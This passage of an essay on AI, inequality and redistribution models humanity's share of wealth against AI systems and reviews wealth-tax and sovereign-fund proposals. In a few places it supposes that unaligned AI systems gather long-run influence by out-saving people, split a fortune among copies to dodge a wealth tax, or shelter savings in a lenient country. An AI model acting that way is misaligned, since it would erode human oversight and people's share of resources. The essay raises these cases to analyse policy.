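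Commenters disagreed about how individual aristocrats fared. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, since landed families were perhaps 1% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century and few of their descendants could live off land today. A third noted that some aristocrats became industrialists and profited from the change. A class can lose most of its share while some of its members get richer and others are ruined, so its total share, like *H*, doesn't show how individual members fare.

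Guaranteeing in 1750 that nobody's share would fall would have kept the landowners on top and their tenants' descendants at the bottom. Few people today wish that had happened, which is a good argument against freezing shares now. It is a weaker argument for letting humanity's total share fall, because what the aristocrats lost went to other people. One of the commenters does apply it to humanity's total, arguing that advanced AI systems may deserve moral consideration too.

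### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Growth makes up for a small share when machines can produce more of what people want, but not when the supply is fixed or when people need to have more of something than their rivals. In *Capital in the 21st Century Ten Years Later* (2025), Thomas Piketty distinguishes inequalities of power and status from monetary inequality, the focus of his 2013 book.

Political power is partly a contest. Suppose A and D pay for opposing campaigns over a new law, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends. If A spends 60 and D spends 4, D has about a 6% chance of winning. If both become a thousand times richer and spend a thousand times more, D's chance stays the same. Alexander accepts that rule by a few is a serious risk, separate from the fear of being poor.

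But power does not have to follow wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary people might keep some influence after their work stops mattering if they can still do enough damage to demand a say. They hope to preserve a limited form of this power, short of the ability to devastate the world, but leave open how.

Land on Earth and old works of art are in fixed supply. If the world became a thousand times richer, the price of a beautiful beach might also rise about a thousandfold. Somebody whose share of the world's wealth had fallen by nine tenths would then be a hundred times richer but able to afford only a tenth as much beach. At present this affects a small part of most people's lives. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income. They expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though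 that may take a long time.

Status depends on comparison, but people can choose different comparisons. Alexander thinks that the difference between having a six-figure and an eight-figure fortune before the AI boom would afterwards matter mainly to the owners' pride, like having a slightly smaller moon than a neighbour. He points out that Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai have kinds of status that are not just a matter of money. Rich and poor people might also live on different planets and never meet, which could reduce envy but would not give anyone more political power.

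*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* adds length of life to these goods. If people can eventually live for as long as they have energy to keep their minds running, the owner of a thousand galaxies can live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Extra years may keep their value long after a bigger mansion stops being worth much. Once people have divided up all the galaxies they can reach, further growth cannot make up for a small share. The owner of one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time, but the difference in lifespan would come from who happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

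## Redistributing among humans while competing with AI

Many people would like humanity to keep its total share but divide it differently. A transfer between people does not immediately change *H*. If A gives D 20 points in the four-holder example, the transfer can affect *H* only later, if D uses those points differently than A would have.

### Saving and spending

Christiano gives an example in which an AI gains influence only by saving a larger share of its resources than people do. Humans hold 99% of the world's resources and invest a tenth of them for the long run, while an unaligned AI holds 1% and invests all of it. Humans therefore invest 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI invests 1%, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9, or about 9%, of long-run influence.

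Suppose rich people hold 66 of humanity's 99 points and invest 12.5% of them, while everyone else holds 33 and invests 5%. Together they still invest 9.9 points, and the AI's long-run share is 9.2%. Suppose 22 points then move from the rich to everyone else. If the recipients spend all 22, human investment falls to 7.15 points and the AI's long-run share rises to 12.3%. If they invest 12.5% of the 22, as the rich would have done, the AI's share stays at 9.2%. If the 22 points go into a public fund that invests everything, the AI's share falls to 3.3%.

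In general, a transfer changes human investment by its size times the difference between the fraction the recipients invest and the fraction the old owners would have invested. Transferring money that a rich person would have spent on a yacht does not lower humanity's total if a poor person spends it on food. Even the worst case here, in which people consume a third of the rich group's wealth, lowers humanity's share by three percentage points, compared with the eight it had already lost by spending nine tenths of what it had.

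Differences in growth rates matter more the longer they last. In the earlier example of unequal growth, one person's 49% and an AI's 1% grew at 10% a year, while everyone else's 50% grew at 5%. Suppose a tax takes 2.5% of the rich person's wealth each year. The table shows the shares after a century.

| Policy | Rich person | Everyone else | Human total (*H*) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 97.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
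| Tax paid out to people whose wealth grows at 5% | 40.7% | 48.8% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Tax paid into a public fund that reinvests everything at 10% | 7.7% | 90.3% | 98.0% | 2.0% |

When people receive the money directly, they keep almost all of their original 50%, but the AI ends up with five times as much as it would have had without the tax. Its share also keeps rising, because no human's wealth now grows at 10%. With the public fund, *H* is the same as with no tax, because the fund and the rich person together own what the rich person would have owned alone.

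But this fund pays out nothing for a hundred years. If it earned 10% and paid out 5%, it would grow at only about 5%, and the AI's wealth would grow faster than the fund too. A transfer held as capital can therefore preserve humanity's total, but its owners have to live on something else or on a small part of the return.

### Taxing savers, or stopping them

Christiano suggests that a majority could respond to a minority's higher saving by taxing savers. In his example, people save 9.9 parts and the AI saves 1. A flat tax on everyone's savings would not change that ratio by itself, so the effect depends on how people use the revenue. A 50% tax would raise 5.45 parts. If people invested a tenth of that, the AI's share would fall from 9.2% to 8.3%, and if they invested all of it, to 4.6%. A 90% tax on the AI's savings alone would bring its share back to 1%, even if none of the revenue were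 invested.

Under the flat tax, human savers pay 4.95 of the 5.45 parts, even though their saving sustains *H*. The tax moves shares from people who save to people who don't, so it violates the individual reading. It may also discourage saving, though someone saving towards a fixed sum might save more to make up for the tax.

A tax that falls only on large fortunes has a further problem with AI, because an AI, unlike a person, can copy itself. An AI with $1 trillion could split the money among 1,001 copies and keep each of them below a $1 billion threshold. The tax office would have to work out which copies serve the same goals and count them as one owner.

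Christiano also points out that a majority can stop a minority. People with 99% of the world's resources could refuse to sell computing power to an unaligned AI, or could shut it down, and then its savings rate would not matter. This works best while the AI is small and people know where it is.

A majority that can stop an AI from accumulating wealth can also stop a family from doing so. That may be a welcome protection for other people if the family is about to own everything, but the majority can use the same power to take what an unpopular group owns.

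### Voting for what nobody would give

A majority might vote for transfers that none of its members would make alone. Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Christiano assumes that welfare is the logarithm of income, so an extra coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's.

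Each noble values a peasant's welfare at a millionth of his own, but a coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does him. He therefore values giving a coin to a peasant at 10,000/1,000,000, or one hundredth, of keeping it, so he keeps it. A tax of one coin on every noble would also take one coin from him, but it would give the peasants a thousand, which he values at ten times the coin he loses. Every noble therefore votes for the tax, even though none gives voluntarily.

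Christiano calls redistribution in such a case a moral public good. Like street lighting, it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so each would rather the others paid. IssaRice's *Moral public goods example* sets up the calculation of the highest tax a noble would accept. With these numbers, a noble likes a 45% tax best, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes, and prefers any tax below 90% to no tax.

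The result holds for nobles with a wide range of generosity. A noble gives voluntarily only if he cares about the peasants as a whole at least a hundred times as much as about himself, but he supports a small tax if he cares about them at least a tenth as much as about himself. A noble between these two thresholds votes for transfers but does not give. The upper threshold is a thousand times the lower one because there are a thousand nobles, and the gap would be wider in a country with millions of taxpayers.

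Wei Dai asked why, if this is right, governments cooperate so little on foreign aid. Rich countries have had a target of giving 0.7% of national income for decades, and most give much less. Christiano replied that governments rarely make binding agreements to fund any public good, so the lack of one for aid is weak evidence about how much people care. But he agreed that Americans don't seem to want to spend much on aid. The kingdom example may fit transfers within a country better than transfers across the world.

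Voters who care only about themselves are less predictable. Any majority can take from the minority, and the next election can produce a different majority and a completely different division, much as the pairs kept breaking up in the colour game. In *When Does Altruism Overcome the Intransitivity of Income Redistribution?*, Wittman argues that modest altruism is enough to make the division stable and equal. He also argues that people are more altruistic when they vote than when they act individually.

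The same reasoning applies to saving on humanity's behalf. A person who wants humans to control most of the future achieves almost nothing by cutting her own spending, but she might vote for a law that makes everybody invest more. If humans invested 30% of their resources instead of 10%, the AI's long-run share in Christiano's example would fall from 9.2% to 3.3%. If voters instead took half of what human savers had put aside and spent it, leaving the AI's savings alone, the AI's share would rise to 16.8%.

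### Proposals for sharing the wealth

Trammell and Patel think their progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality under full automation, unless the rich become far more philanthropic than they have ever been. They also expect poor countries to lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make underused workers more productive. A tax that rich countries collected and spent at home would not help poor countries catch up.

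They make this case without setting a rate. The economist Gabriel Zucman has a more modest and more detailed plan. *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard for ultra-high-net-worth individuals* (2024) proposes that people with more than $1 billion pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Countries could collect it through an income tax or a wealth tax.

The tax would reduce humanity's total wealth only slightly. The richest 0.001% own about 6% of the world's wealth, and 2% of that is 0.12% of the total. Even if they would have reinvested all of this money and the recipients spend all of it, *H* falls only from 99% to 98.9% in a century, assuming human and AI wealth otherwise grow at the same rate. The tax might still be enough to stop wealth from concentrating at its recent pace, since the fortunes of the richest 0.001% have grown about 1.4 percentage points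 a year faster than everyone else's. It would do much less if automation made returns many times higher.

Writing in Mint in 2026, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes giving people a "universal basic share" of the global economy's profits, partly through wealth taxes, so that what ordinary people receive grows with the economy. A basic income lifts people above a minimum, but that minimum can become a tiny fraction of what the rich receive. Basu thinks economists can no longer justify worrying about poverty while ignoring inequality, because a few very rich people are gaining so much political influence.

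A fixed fraction of profits protects people's share of income better than a fixed payment does, but it costs more in competition with AI. If profits are 10% of wealth and people receive and spend a tenth of those profits, the cost is 1% of wealth every year. In an earlier example, that much extra spending lowered *H* from 99% to 97.3% in a century, and *H* kept falling afterwards. People could reduce the loss by reinvesting part of what they received. Basu leaves the details open, including whether people would own anything they could keep or only receive payments.

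Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would give the public part ownership of companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would issue new stock until the US Treasury held half of every class of its shares. Someone who owned 10% of a company would then own 5%, but the company would have the same machines as before, so *H* would not change on the day of the transfer.

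The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, and no payout could force it to sell its shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that everyone in America could receive more than $1,000 a year. That would take about $350 billion a year, which would have to come mainly from dividends if the fund kept its shares. Private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. If the companies invested less to afford this, the fund would grow more slowly.

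Only Americans would gain. A pensioner in Norway who owns stock in one of these companies would lose half of her stake, and people in poor countries would get nothing. A seven-member commission, rather than individual Americans, would control the shares, casting the fund's votes and choosing board members. The president would nominate the commission's members from lists that congressional leaders supply. The board members could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. This would concentrate considerable influence in the commission, but it would also give the public a way to block a company from building a dangerous AI system, which could protect humanity's total more than any amount of saving.

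Sanders introduced the bill as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026) listed no later action as of mid-August. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no other official cosponsors. President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, without specifying their size. According to Fortune, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use such stakes to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. These would give each child a holding in their own name, but would leave out children without an account.

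California has gone less far toward "universal basic capital" than its announcements suggest. The term means giving residents stakes in assets such as stocks, bonds or wealth funds, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. On 21 May 2026, the Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) that the state would explore the idea, but the phrase does not appear in the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026).

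The order comes closest when it instructs the state's business development office to evaluate employee-owned companies and look for rules that hinder them. Governor Gavin Newsom also gave the labour agency 180 days, until 17 November 2026, to review severance pay, including severance paid in stock. The order took effect immediately, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and by itself it changes nobody's share. Employee ownership would also do little for someone who had already lost their job to a machine.

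### Capital flight and rival states

Basu warns that if one country adopted a universal basic share alone, owners might move so much capital abroad that its economy collapsed. *American Affairs* cites France, where it says tax evasion and capital flight rose sharply and investment slowed after President François Hollande introduced a 75% tax on income above €1 million in 2012. The Center Square quotes critics of the Sanders bill who predict that it would drive AI companies offshore and put American ones at a disadvantage.

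The danger here is to redistribution and to the country that tries it, not to *H*. When a billionaire moves a company from Paris to Geneva, the people who would have received the tax revenue lose it.

Governments can reduce the problem in some ways without a world agreement. In 2010 the United States passed FATCA, a law that makes foreign banks report their American clients' accounts or face a heavy tax on payments from the US. The World Inequality Lab argued in its 2022 report that FATCA shows that one country's action can lead to wide cooperation fairly quickly.

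The same report describes how a country could act alone against companies that book their profits in tax havens. The country would calculate what a company would owe if every country charged a minimum rate, then collect the difference between that amount and what the company paid. For example, if a company pays 5% on $100 million of profit in a haven and the minimum is 15%, the difference is $10 million. The company could not escape this tax by moving its headquarters if it still sold in the country that collects it. The Sanders bill also includes rules against companies that move abroad to avoid its tax.

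Basu prefers an international agreement and points to the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization as precedents that would have seemed impossible a century ago. Zucman (2023) also argues for more ambitious cooperation. He notes that today's tax systems largely date from the 1950s and rely heavily on payroll and value-added taxes. Payroll taxes would raise very little if machines did most of the work.

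Rivalry between states is a harder objection to answer, because a government may fear being outgrown even if no capital leaves. The two-nation example showed that a fixed payment to citizens reduces a nation's share far less than promising them half of all future income. Such a government could start with a fixed payment, or put the money into a fund that invests in the country's own industry. Neither option would satisfy someone who wants citizens to receive a constant share of income immediately.

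Competition for capital could also reduce humanity's total share if one country let AI systems own property tax-free while other countries taxed human savers heavily. AI systems would then save in that country, and their wealth would grow faster than people's. Other countries could tax the AI systems' income from sales to local residents, as they could with a company in a tax haven, but only if they could find out who really owned the business.
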